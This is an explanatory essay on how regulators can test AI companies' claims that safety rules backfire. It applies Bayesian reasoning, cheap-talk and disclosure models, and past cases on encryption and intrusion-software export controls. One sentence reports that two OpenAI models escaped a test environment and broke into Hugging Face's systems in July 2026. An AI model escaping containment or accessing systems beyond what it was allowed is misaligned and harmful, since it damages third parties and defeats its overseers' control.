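# How regulators can test AI companies' claims that safety requires fewer restrictions

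## What are companies saying when they say a rule would make AI less safe?

A safety objection is an argument that a government should drop, loosen or delay a rule because the rule would make people less safe. Carmakers, drug companies and banks have all made such arguments. AI companies and their allies now use them against rules on what data the companies may collect, who may use their models, when they may release a new one, and what they may agree with competitors.

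Some of these objections are right. A rule can have effects that legislators didn't foresee, and the engineers who run a system are often the first to notice them. But a company that dislikes a rule because it costs money will usually be more persuasive if it objects on safety grounds. Regulators have a hard time checking such claims, because the company owns the usage logs, test results and incident records that would settle them.

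### Safety objections and their neighbours

Companies usually combine safety objections with other arguments when they write to lawmakers. In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models adopt plans to prevent catastrophes. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, made economic and competitive arguments that the bill would slow innovation, push engineers out of California and threaten the American lead in technology. He also made a safety argument, that states would compete with the federal government for the few experts on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that the country would end up worse protected. Someone could check this by asking how many such experts California meant to hire. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, according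 to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The reply was fair, because Kwon's point about experts would apply equally to any state law on catastrophic risk, whatever the law required.

Other opponents of the bill each emphasized one kind of argument. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warned of lost innovation, lost investment and a weaker United States. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned that the bill risked "making AI less safe — not more", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. In a joint letter with the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Mozilla (2024) gave part of the reasoning, which was that researchers, civil society and regulators can test open models more easily than closed ones. If the bill discouraged developers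 from releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, fewer outsiders could look for faults. A regulator can test this argument by checking whether the bill would discourage such releases and whether fewer releases would reduce outside testing.

Competition with China can also be the basis for a safety objection, but the argument needs extra steps. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and would gain from burdens on their American rivals. To make this a safety claim, he would also have had to show that the rules would slow American developers enough to change who leads, and that this change would leave people worse protected, but he offered no evidence for either.

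### How a rule could do harm

Data rules limit what a developer can collect, keep or reuse. A developer that cannot keep records of how people use its model may miss a fraud ring, or a user who seeks dangerous instructions in small pieces over many conversations. If it cannot train or test on examples of a harm, its model may fail to recognise that harm.

When a model can find security flaws, a rule limiting who may use it takes a tool away from people who repair software as well as from those who attack it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has spoken of a "defenders window". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes this as a limited period when defenders can use frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to strengthen critical systems before powerful means of attack spread. If Brockman is right, every month of restricted access leaves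 defenders less time to do this, a concern that applies to the US government's June 2026 limits on two of Anthropic's models.

Rules on release require tests, approvals or waiting periods. Developers find some faults only when many people use a system, so delaying release can also delay repairs. And while a safer product waits for approval, people keep using the more dangerous thing it would replace.

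The last way a rule could make AI less safe is by discouraging cooperation. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, so a company that discovers a new kind of attack may not warn its rivals because its lawyers fear an accusation of collusion. Companies base their requests for relief from antitrust law on this fear.

### An old form of argument

When companies say a rule would make AI less safe, they are making what the economist Albert Hirschman called the "perversity" argument, that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he studied two centuries of opposition to reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state, and found opponents returning to the same few arguments. Besides perversity, they argued that a reform would change nothing ("futility") or would endanger some earlier achievement ("jeopardy"). Hirschman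 accepted that reforms can backfire, but thought this happened less often than opponents claimed. He also found that reformers have stock arguments of their own, including the claim that disaster will follow unless the government acts at once.

Mozilla's warning about SB 1047 is a pure perversity argument because it claims that a safety law will reduce safety. OpenAI (2025) argued futility when it warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". A useless rule may deserve repeal, but it does not endanger anyone. Objections to privacy rules and antitrust law come closer to jeopardy, because they claim that protecting privacy or competition would harm safety.

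When a company says a rule would make AI less safe, it is often describing a risk trade-off, in which reducing one risk raises another. Blood thinners, for example, prevent strokes but cause bleeding, and doctors prescribe them when the strokes avoided outweigh the bleeding. To make a case against the rule, the company has to show that the rule would add more risk than it removes, as well as that a trade-off exists.

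### Four conditions

A safety objection succeeds only if four things hold:

1. The rule really stops an activity.
2. The activity reduces harm.
3. No narrower change to the rule would free the activity.
4. The gain in safety exceeds the harm that the rule prevents.

A hypothetical privacy rule orders banks to delete payment records after 30 days. A bank asks the regulator to repeal it because its fraud detection system looks for patterns across a full year.

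The regulator first checks whether the rule already lets banks keep the records they need to prevent crime. If it does, the objection fails. If it doesn't, the bank must show that older records help, which it can do by running its system on past payments twice, once with a month of history and once with a year. Suppose that out of 10,000 attempted frauds a year, the system catches 8,000 with the shorter history and 8,600 with the longer one. At an average loss of $400, the 600 extra catches save customers $240,000 a year.

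The rule also prevents losses from theft. Suppose the bank has a million customers, thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the older records, and a theft would cost each customer $20. The expected loss is $400,000 a year, which is more than the savings from fraud detection. Repeal would therefore leave customers worse off, even though the bank told the truth about its system.

But perhaps the system needs only the amount, time and recipient of each payment. If the bank may keep only those details, and their theft would cost each customer $2.50, the expected loss falls to $50,000 and the trade becomes worthwhile. The regulator should then refuse the repeal and grant a narrow exemption, which permits only the activity needed for safety and leaves the rest of the rule in force.

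In real cases, it is seldom possible to put dollar figures on both sides, but as in the example, different people can answer each question. A government lawyer can find out what a rule forbids by reading it. Usually only the company can measure whether the forbidden activity reduces harm, but regulators have two main ways to get that evidence without relying on the company's word. One is an independent audit, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines a company's claims or practices. The other is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes or adapts rules for selected firms, for a limited time and under supervision. The final weighing, of privacy against fraud in this example, is a choice about values, and a company has no special standing to make it.

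Some prominent objections to SB 1047 could be refuted by reading the bill. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, an article sharply critical of the companies, pointed out that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty.

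Anthropic's July letter (Anthropic, 2024) did better, at least in part, because it tied some objections to particular clauses. The company wrote that one passage might bar outsiders from testing a model until somebody had tested it, and asked legislators to remove the passage. It also wrote that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would probably distract the people responding to them, and asked for 15 days. Both are safety objections with a narrow remedy. In the same letter, Anthropic made much broader requests. It wanted California to abandon a planned oversight agency, narrow whistleblower protections and give up most enforcement before a catastrophe had happened. One of its reasons was that officials might be wrong about which precautions work. That may be true, but it is far harder to test than a claim about a reporting deadline, and the remedy would have removed a large part of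 the bill.

### Belief and truth

Whether a company believes its objection is a separate question from whether the objection is true. A claim is sincere if the speaker believes it and strategic if the speaker makes it for its effect. A claim can be both, since a lobbyist may well believe the argument that helps their case. The strategic bank in the table would say the same thing whether or not it believed the claim.

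| | The rule does block useful fraud detection | The rule does not block useful fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | The bank's engineers have tested the system and give an accurate warning. | The engineers are honestly mistaken, because they never tried a shorter history. |
| **Strategic** | The bank wants the records for advertising, but its fraud system needs them too. | The bank wants the records for advertising, and its fraud system works as well without them. |

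A regulator who judges only by motive will get two of these cases wrong. They will accept a claim that is sincere but mistaken, and reject an accurate warning because the company making it was promoting itself.

The distinction also applies to companies that ask for more regulation. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's existing AI safety law. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also said the public might need the protections anyway, and saw no contradiction between the two.

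### What the companies have asked for since 2024

None of the major AI companies supported SB 1047 when Lovely surveyed their positions in mid-August 2024. Google and Meta openly opposed it. Meta complained that the bill required compliance with standards that did not exist and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. After legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that a state agency would set binding requirements for auditors and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill.

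Wiener's next bill, SB 53, demanded less. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it that September, partly because it relied on disclosure rather than the technical measures SB 1047 had prescribed. A month earlier, in the letter that raised competition with China, Lehane had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with state requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He argued that national bodies can do testing that a state cannot. That argument fails the first condition for a safety objection, because a company that publishes a safety plan in California can still test its models with the federal government. Lehane was objecting to duplication. A California State Assembly committee's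 analysis of the bill also recorded opposition from two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI supported the law only after Newsom had signed it.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Chamber of Progress called for a veto, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the bill's broad definitions and warned of "a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Clark's second point is hard to reconcile with the bill, which covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. The AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for open-source developers, predicted that laboratories would cut back research in New York and that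 open-source development would suffer most. These objections were mainly about cost and innovation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version of the bill in December. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and that developers no longer had to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same length Anthropic had called a distraction in 2024. Anthropic probably never thought the point decisive, since by August 2024 it was describing SB 1047's remaining burdens, including short reporting periods, as likely to be manageable. Its claim that such a deadline is a distraction is still unresolved, but will soon be easy to test. When the New York law takes effect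 in January 2027, companies that have worked under California's 15-day deadline will also have to meet the 72-hour one. A regulator could then ask them who wrote each report and whether writing it delayed the repair.

In 2026 the two companies began asking for binding rules while seeking looser ones elsewhere. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* compulsory third-party testing for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government power to block models that fail. He also asked for faster approval of drugs that AI helps to discover, partly because this "may help with biodefense". That is a safety objection to existing drug regulation, but Amodei made it in half a sentence and offered no evidence for it.

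OpenAI's positions moved further. In April it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would exempt frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill. In July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. By September Lehane was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsing four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessment and one on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He also asked Congress to exempt small developers and to keep frontier safety rules from becoming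 a policy on open-weight models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both drew suspicion for requesting regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. She is probably right, since a company is unlikely to lobby for rules it expects to ruin it. Whether compulsory testing would catch a dangerous model depends on the quality of the tests, not on what Amodei or Lehane hoped to gain by proposing it.

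## How much is a claim worth when the speaker gains from being believed?

A company's motive affects how much a regulator should learn from its safety objection, though it doesn't determine whether the objection is true. If a company would object to a rule whether or not the rule was dangerous, the regulator learns nothing from the objection. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with sellers and job applicants in mind, and much of what they found applies to lobbying.

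### How far a claim should move belief

Bayes' rule is the formula for changing a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance that the company makes the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the company makes it if it is false)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a data rule stops useful safety work. The company dislikes the rule either way, so it would say that the rule stops this work with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.8 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying the regulator's initial odds of 0.43 by this ratio gives odds of about 0.48, so the company's claim raises the regulator's probability only to about 0.33.

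Now suppose an auditor is going to read the company's logs, and the risk of exposure lowers to 0.2 the chance that the company would make the claim if it were false. The likelihood ratio becomes 4.5, and the same claim raises the regulator's belief to about 0.66. The company wants the same thing and uses the same words in both cases, which differ only in how likely it would be to make the claim if it were false.

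In the version without an auditor, silence would be more informative than the claim. If a company that nearly always complains says nothing, belief in the claim falls from 0.30 to about 0.18.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls news "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and shows that neutral news should not change anyone's beliefs. An objection from a company that always objects is neutral in this sense, so it is not evidence that the rule is harmless, though people often treat it that way. It would be evidence of that only if the company were more likely to object to harmless rules than to dangerous ones.

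Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a regulator can estimate them by checking how many rules a company has called dangerous and what happened after those rules took effect.

### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver does better when the two want similar things.

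Suppose a rule does somewhere between 0 and 100 units of harm to safety, with every value equally likely, and the regulator wants to loosen it by exactly that amount. The company always wants it loosened by 10 units more. If the regulator took the company at its word, the company would add 10 to the true figure. A regulator who expected this would subtract 10, so the company would add 20, and so on, which means the regulator can't believe any exact figure the company gives.

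The company can still credibly say whether the harm is low (below 30) or high (above 30). The regulator then loosens the rule by the midpoint of the reported range, 15 or 65. If the true figure is 20, the company wants 30 units of loosening, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it says "low". If the true figure is 40, it wants 50 units, which is closer to 65, so it says "high". Both reports are honest.

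When the company wants 20 units more than the regulator does, the boundary falls from 30 to 10, so "high" covers nine-tenths of all cases. At 25 units the boundary reaches zero, and the regulator learns nothing from what the company says.

A company that wants a rule gone altogether has reason to call it dangerous whether or not it is, so that general claim carries almost no information. The company may be more believable about which parts of the rule are worst, because it has less reason to lie about their order. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 was useful in this way because it singled out one passage on testing and one deadline.

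### Facts a regulator can check

In cheap talk models, the sender can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with models in which the listener can verify information, so the sender can hide facts but cannot lie about them. Milgrom's paper presents one of the first models of this second kind, which he calls a persuasion game. His main example is a salesman facing a buyer, but he also mentions a regulated firm facing a regulator.

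Suppose a company has measured how many extra attacks it could catch if a rule let it keep more data, and the answer could be anything from 0 to 40 per thousand. If companies never published such results, the regulator would assume the average, 20. A company with a result above 20 would then gain by publishing it. The regulator would realise that silent companies had results below 20, and would assume 10. Companies with results above 10 would then publish too, and this would continue until every company with a result above zero had published. Milgrom proved this for a seller and a buyer. In equilibrium, the seller discloses everything that matters, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be.

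The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If a company says its system caught "at least 100" attacks, the regulator should assume it caught about 100.

Companies supply less evidence than this theory predicts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and comments from trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as those from businesses. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The count is a rough guide, because it covers businesses of every kind and can miss a company's own data that it puts directly into its comment. But it gives regulators a good reason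 to ask companies for their figures.

People are also too trusting when a speaker withholds information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment with a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed good results and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of missing results unless they had repeated feedback. Regulators seldom get such feedback, because once legislators drop a rule, nobody sees what it would have done.

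### When silence is not bad news

Milgrom's result depends on the regulator being able to tell when a company is hiding something, but a regulator may not know which tests a company has run. Suppose a company runs 20 separate tests of a useless safety measure, each with a 5% chance of a falsely favourable result. It has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result, which it can publish truthfully. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A regulator who receives three studies should therefore ask how many the company ran.

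A lab can also lose by revealing evidence. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI lab that has proof of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but it also hints that the lab is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up. Suppose that a warning is worth $10 million to the lab, that preparing it costs between nothing and $20 million, with every amount equally likely, and that the rival is sure to speed up. An advanced lab that would lose $8 million when the rival speeds up will issue a warning only if preparation costs less than $2 million, which happens 10% of the time. A less advanced lab that would lose $4 million will issue one 30% of the time, so both labs usually stay silent despite having proof of danger.

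A company with good evidence against a rule could stay silent because publishing the evidence would reveal how its systems work or describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed. But it could still show the evidence to the regulator in confidence, so refusing to do that is more suspicious than not publishing it.

Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet, because the rule is new or nobody has run the test. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) asks whether sellers will test too little when testing is costly. A company that fears a bad result has an additional reason not to test.

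The regulator can propose a test and see how the company reacts. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves that when two people disagree, each expects an informative test to move the other closer to their own view, on average. Suppose the company is 90% sure of its claim, the regulator is 30% sure, and a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time. The company should expect the trial to raise the regulator's belief to about 49% on average. If the company knows its claim is false, it should expect the regulator's belief to fall to about 20% on average. An honest company therefore has a reason to welcome the trial, unless it is expensive or badly designed. An overconfident company has the same reason, so the regulator still has to run the trial.

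### What rivals will reveal

If a company hides a fact, a competitor or a campaign group may reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant information. A regulator who knows the subject and understands what each party wants may not need competition, because the regulator's scepticism alone can force a company to disclose what it knows. For a regulator without that knowledge, competition is not generally enough. It works best when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since a fact that hurts one side then helps the other.

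AI companies' interests conflict on some questions but not on others. A company that sells access to a closed model and one that gives away an open-weight model have good reason to correct each other about rules on access. They have much less reason to do so about a reporting duty that would cost them both money. A rival also can't reveal what is in logs it has never seen. Kartik and colleagues found that when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose them, so adding more parties can leave the decision-maker knowing less.

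### Making false claims expensive

Most lobbying falls between cheap talk and checkable fact, because companies can lie but may pay for it later. A false claim pays when

gain from the claim > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a false claim would save a company $50 million by getting a rule dropped. The claim has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the company $100 million in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is only $10 million, so the company can expect to profit from lying. To deter the lie, either the penalty must rise above $500 million or the chance of detection above 50%.

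Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the penalty. A huge penalty would also frighten companies whose claims are honest but uncertain. Suppose it cut the chance that a company makes a claim to 0.1 when the claim is false, but from 0.9 to 0.5 when it is true. Each claim would then raise the regulator's belief from 0.30 to about 0.68, slightly more than in the auditor example, but the regulator would never hear half of the true warnings. A penalty for lying also does nothing about honest mistakes, which an audit can catch.

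Evidence can help even if a company could fake it, as long as faking it is harder than telling the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models a legal system that sets fines according to evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on how a party has behaved. He argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for such a system, even when it is available. For example, a company that uses old conversations to find attackers can hand over two years of case files in an afternoon, while a company that doesn't would have to invent them.

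Costly actions can also be evidence for a claim. In Michael Spence's model of education, which Milgrom summarises, talented workers get more education than others do, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of talent. Likewise, a company that gives up revenue because of a danger is more believable than one that only talks about the danger.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Anthropic presumably gave up some sales, which is evidence that it believed the warning, but it also got a lot of attention for its model. In Ding's model, if a lab gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it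 too, its willingness to accept a loss to give the warning shows that the warning reduces risk overall. That conclusion no longer follows if the lab also gets an outside reward, such as attention.

### Signs a regulator can look for

A regulator without test results can still learn something from a company's behaviour, such as whether it acts on its claim when no rule is at stake. If a developer says that it must keep users' conversations to catch criminals, it should have had people searching them for criminals before anyone proposed a limit. This evidence can mislead, because a company may have done nothing only because the danger is new, or may have built a safety programme partly to impress regulators. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies' privacy and safety techniques also serve as tools of legal influence.

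A regulator can also compare what a company tells it with what the company tells investors, employees and other governments. A company that tells legislators that a reporting rule would cripple its security team, and tells investors that the cost is trivial, has misled one of them. But some positions may only appear to conflict. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts the industry's fight against SB 1047 with the safety agreements AI companies made with the US government, but a company can sincerely prefer federal testing to a state law.

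Private statements are also better evidence of belief than of truth. Engineers whose project depends on a dataset may sincerely tell colleagues that the dataset is vital for safety. If they would come to believe this with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false, their opinion should raise the regulator's belief only from 0.30 to 0.33, just as the lobbyist's claim did. The threat of a penalty won't help, because the engineers don't think they are lying.

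Agreement from rivals and disinterested experts counts for more if they reached their views independently, because the regulator can then multiply the likelihood ratios. Two independent claims with a ratio of 4.5 each would raise the regulator's belief from 0.30 to about 0.90. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, belief should stay at 0.66, the level after the first claim. The strongest support comes from a competitor who would profit from the rule but still says it is dangerous.

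Rivals can also agree because they share an interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In the paper's model, even firms that care only about profit can have reason to slow down, because a disaster would end profits for all of them. The executives may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their interests conflicted. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the US government to support work on tools for such a slowdown. A regulator should give most weight to the signatories who neither work for the companies nor depend on their money.

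Regulators' most useful question is probably whether the company would accept a narrow exemption. A bank that wants old payment records only to catch fraud loses little if the exemption bars it from using them for advertising. If it insists on full repeal, it should be able to explain why. It may have a good reason, such as being unable to separate the two uses without rebuilding its systems, or having to wait for permission during an attack. Acceptance can also mislead, because an exemption for "security purposes" may cover nearly everything the company wanted to do.

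A company can show all of these signs and still be right. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialist firms that adapt its technology for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, presumably because the developer leaves more of the safety work to them. A specialist could therefore oppose such a standard to save money and still be right that it would reduce safety. But the specialist might not like the remedy, because in the model, suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists produce more safety than no regulation.

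### Bootleggers and Baptists

Interested parties often have sincere allies. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators about costs. He was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of expensive rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists give politicians an argument they can repeat in public, and both groups get the laws they want.

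Yandle was writing about support for regulation, but similar coalitions form against it. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper, applies his theory to a period of deregulation and finds the same pattern. In the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz had investments to protect, while EleutherAI worried about open research. The roles are not always so clear. Mozilla and Hugging Face made the same argument as EleutherAI, but they also have a stake in open software.

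Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it, so their support does not make the Baptists wrong. But the regulator should judge the argument as if only the Baptists had made it, and give no extra weight to the bootleggers' support.

Regulators can also propose something that only one of the partners would want. Baptists, for example, would welcome more arrests of bootleggers. Similarly, California's legislators could have asked opponents of SB 1047 whether they would drop their objections if the bill exempted open-weight models and kept every duty on closed ones. Whether or not it was wise policy, the exemption would have met Mozilla's concern about outside testing, and legislators could have learned from the replies which opponents had other reasons for fighting the bill.

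## When did past warnings that a rule would harm safety prove right?

In three well-documented cases, businesses with money at stake warned that American rules on encryption, hacking tools and car airbags would endanger people, and later events at least partly supported their warnings.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so American companies could sell it at home but could generally export only a weakened "export-grade" version. The usual limit was a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all.

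The government also wanted to be able to listen to encrypted domestic calls. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed with NIST, a civilian standards agency. In this "key escrow" system, described in Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the chip started every call by sending a copy of the call's key, encrypted with a second key that the government knew. Police with a court warrant could then unscramble the call. Nobody had to use Clipper, but the government hoped it would become the standard.

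Software companies and cryptographers objected that weak keys endangered everyone who relied on them. If an American agency could break a key, so could criminals and foreign spies once they had fast enough computers. Critics of the Clipper chip added that thieves would target the government's store of keys, and that outsiders could not check the chip's cipher because it was classified.

The software companies had a commercial motive, since the limits drove away foreign customers. According to *Anatomy of a Logjam* (2015), an article by the security company Sophos, American firms imported encryption software that had no export restrictions. But many of the cryptographers had nothing to sell, and Blaze's employer, AT&T, had an opposing interest because it made a telephone scrambler built around the Clipper chip.

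The claim about weak keys was easy to test, because anyone could try to break one. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations for eight days. The keys also gave less protection every year, because the rule fixed their length while computers became faster. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, a search that takes eight days will take about 11 minutes on computers built 15 years later.

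Blaze (1994) tested the Clipper chip and showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a user could keep the chip's encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist whom the government chose to help evaluate the chip, told The New York Times (1994) that she did not think this undermined Clipper. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design aim and that using it was voluntary.

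Blaze had weakened the government's argument for the chip, because the criminals the government most wanted to hear would have the most reason to disable its access. This matters for the fourth condition, since a rule that criminals can get round prevents less harm. He had not shown that honest users' calls were at risk.

The government's main reason for the export limits was harder to examine because the evidence was secret. It feared that strong encryption would stop its intelligence agencies from reading the messages they intercepted. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was able to examine the evidence because most of its members had security clearances. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended loosening the export limits step by step without abolishing them.

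Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. In 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review, but kept its bans on sales to embargoed countries.

Software continued to accept the weak keys after the rule ended. Browsers and websites had supported them in the 1990s to work with export versions of the same software, and many still did 15 years later. In 2015 researchers announced two flaws, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that could reduce a modern user's connection to export-grade encryption. An attacker could then read or alter data passing between the user and a website. Peter Bassill, who writes about computer security, traces both flaws to the export era. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found that they could use Logjam to compromise connections to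 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular. The flaws threatened Americans too, although the limits had applied only to exports.

Neither discovery included a count of victims, and the people who left the old keys enabled share the blame. But a regulator weighing the export limits in 1995 would probably have considered only the buyers of export-grade products and missed everyone at risk twenty years later.

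The export limits met the first two conditions, because they stopped American companies from selling strong encryption abroad and strong encryption protects people. They probably met the fourth too, since foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere and the committee members who could see secret evidence still favoured wider use. They did not meet the third, because the government could allow most exports and keep some controls. Clipper fails the first condition because the chip was voluntary and did not stop anyone from using something better.

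### Licences for intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States, most of the European Union and Russia, on which weapons and sensitive technologies should need an export licence. In December 2013 its members extended it to tools for creating or controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's defences to take its data or take control of it. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* lists "state trojans" and "spyware" among the popular names for these programs. The US government had backed the change to keep such programs from repressive regimes.

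Each country writes its own rules to carry out the agreement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published the American draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in May 2015. The draft required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, according to The Government Contractor, a legal journal. It also covered technology for developing intrusion software. The bureau took this technology to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

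Security researchers objected that these words described their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to write a program that exploits it, as an attacker would. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in software made by a company in Munich. An official could treat a working demonstration of the flaw as technology for developing intrusion software, in which case she would need a licence before sending it to the company, the only one able to repair the flaw. An attacker who had found the same flaw could exploit it while she waited.

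The problem could arise within one office, because American export law can apply to a conversation with a foreign colleague. According to *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software*, an article by the law firm Wiggin, Americans would in most cases have needed a licence to share such know-how with a foreign person.

Security firms stood to gain from a looser rule. Symantec, a large American security company, warned that the draft would "severely damage legitimate vulnerability research and security testing worldwide", as The Washington Times (2015) reported. Symantec would also have had to apply for the licences. Sellers of spyware would have gained even more if the government had dropped the controls altogether.

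But people with less to gain agreed. Sergey Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the draft was overbroad and vague and would directly affect his research, though he also disclosed strong ties to industry. Privacy International's view was better evidence, because the group had campaigned for limits on spyware exports and had reason to want the controls to succeed. It too wrote that the draft lacked clear protection for research.

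When the bureau published the draft, it asked specifically about harmful effects on vulnerability research and gave the public two months to answer. During that time it also published answers to common questions, but Bratus said these did not resolve the text's breadth or ambiguity. Anyone could check this kind of objection by comparing the draft's wording with researchers' everyday work, so the bureau did not need a company's private records.

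EFF, a digital rights group, compared the American draft with a British rule that carried out the same agreement but avoided the problem. The British rule did not try to control intrusion software itself and left vulnerability reporting alone. This was strong evidence on the third condition, because it showed that a government could control spyware tools without controlling bug reports.

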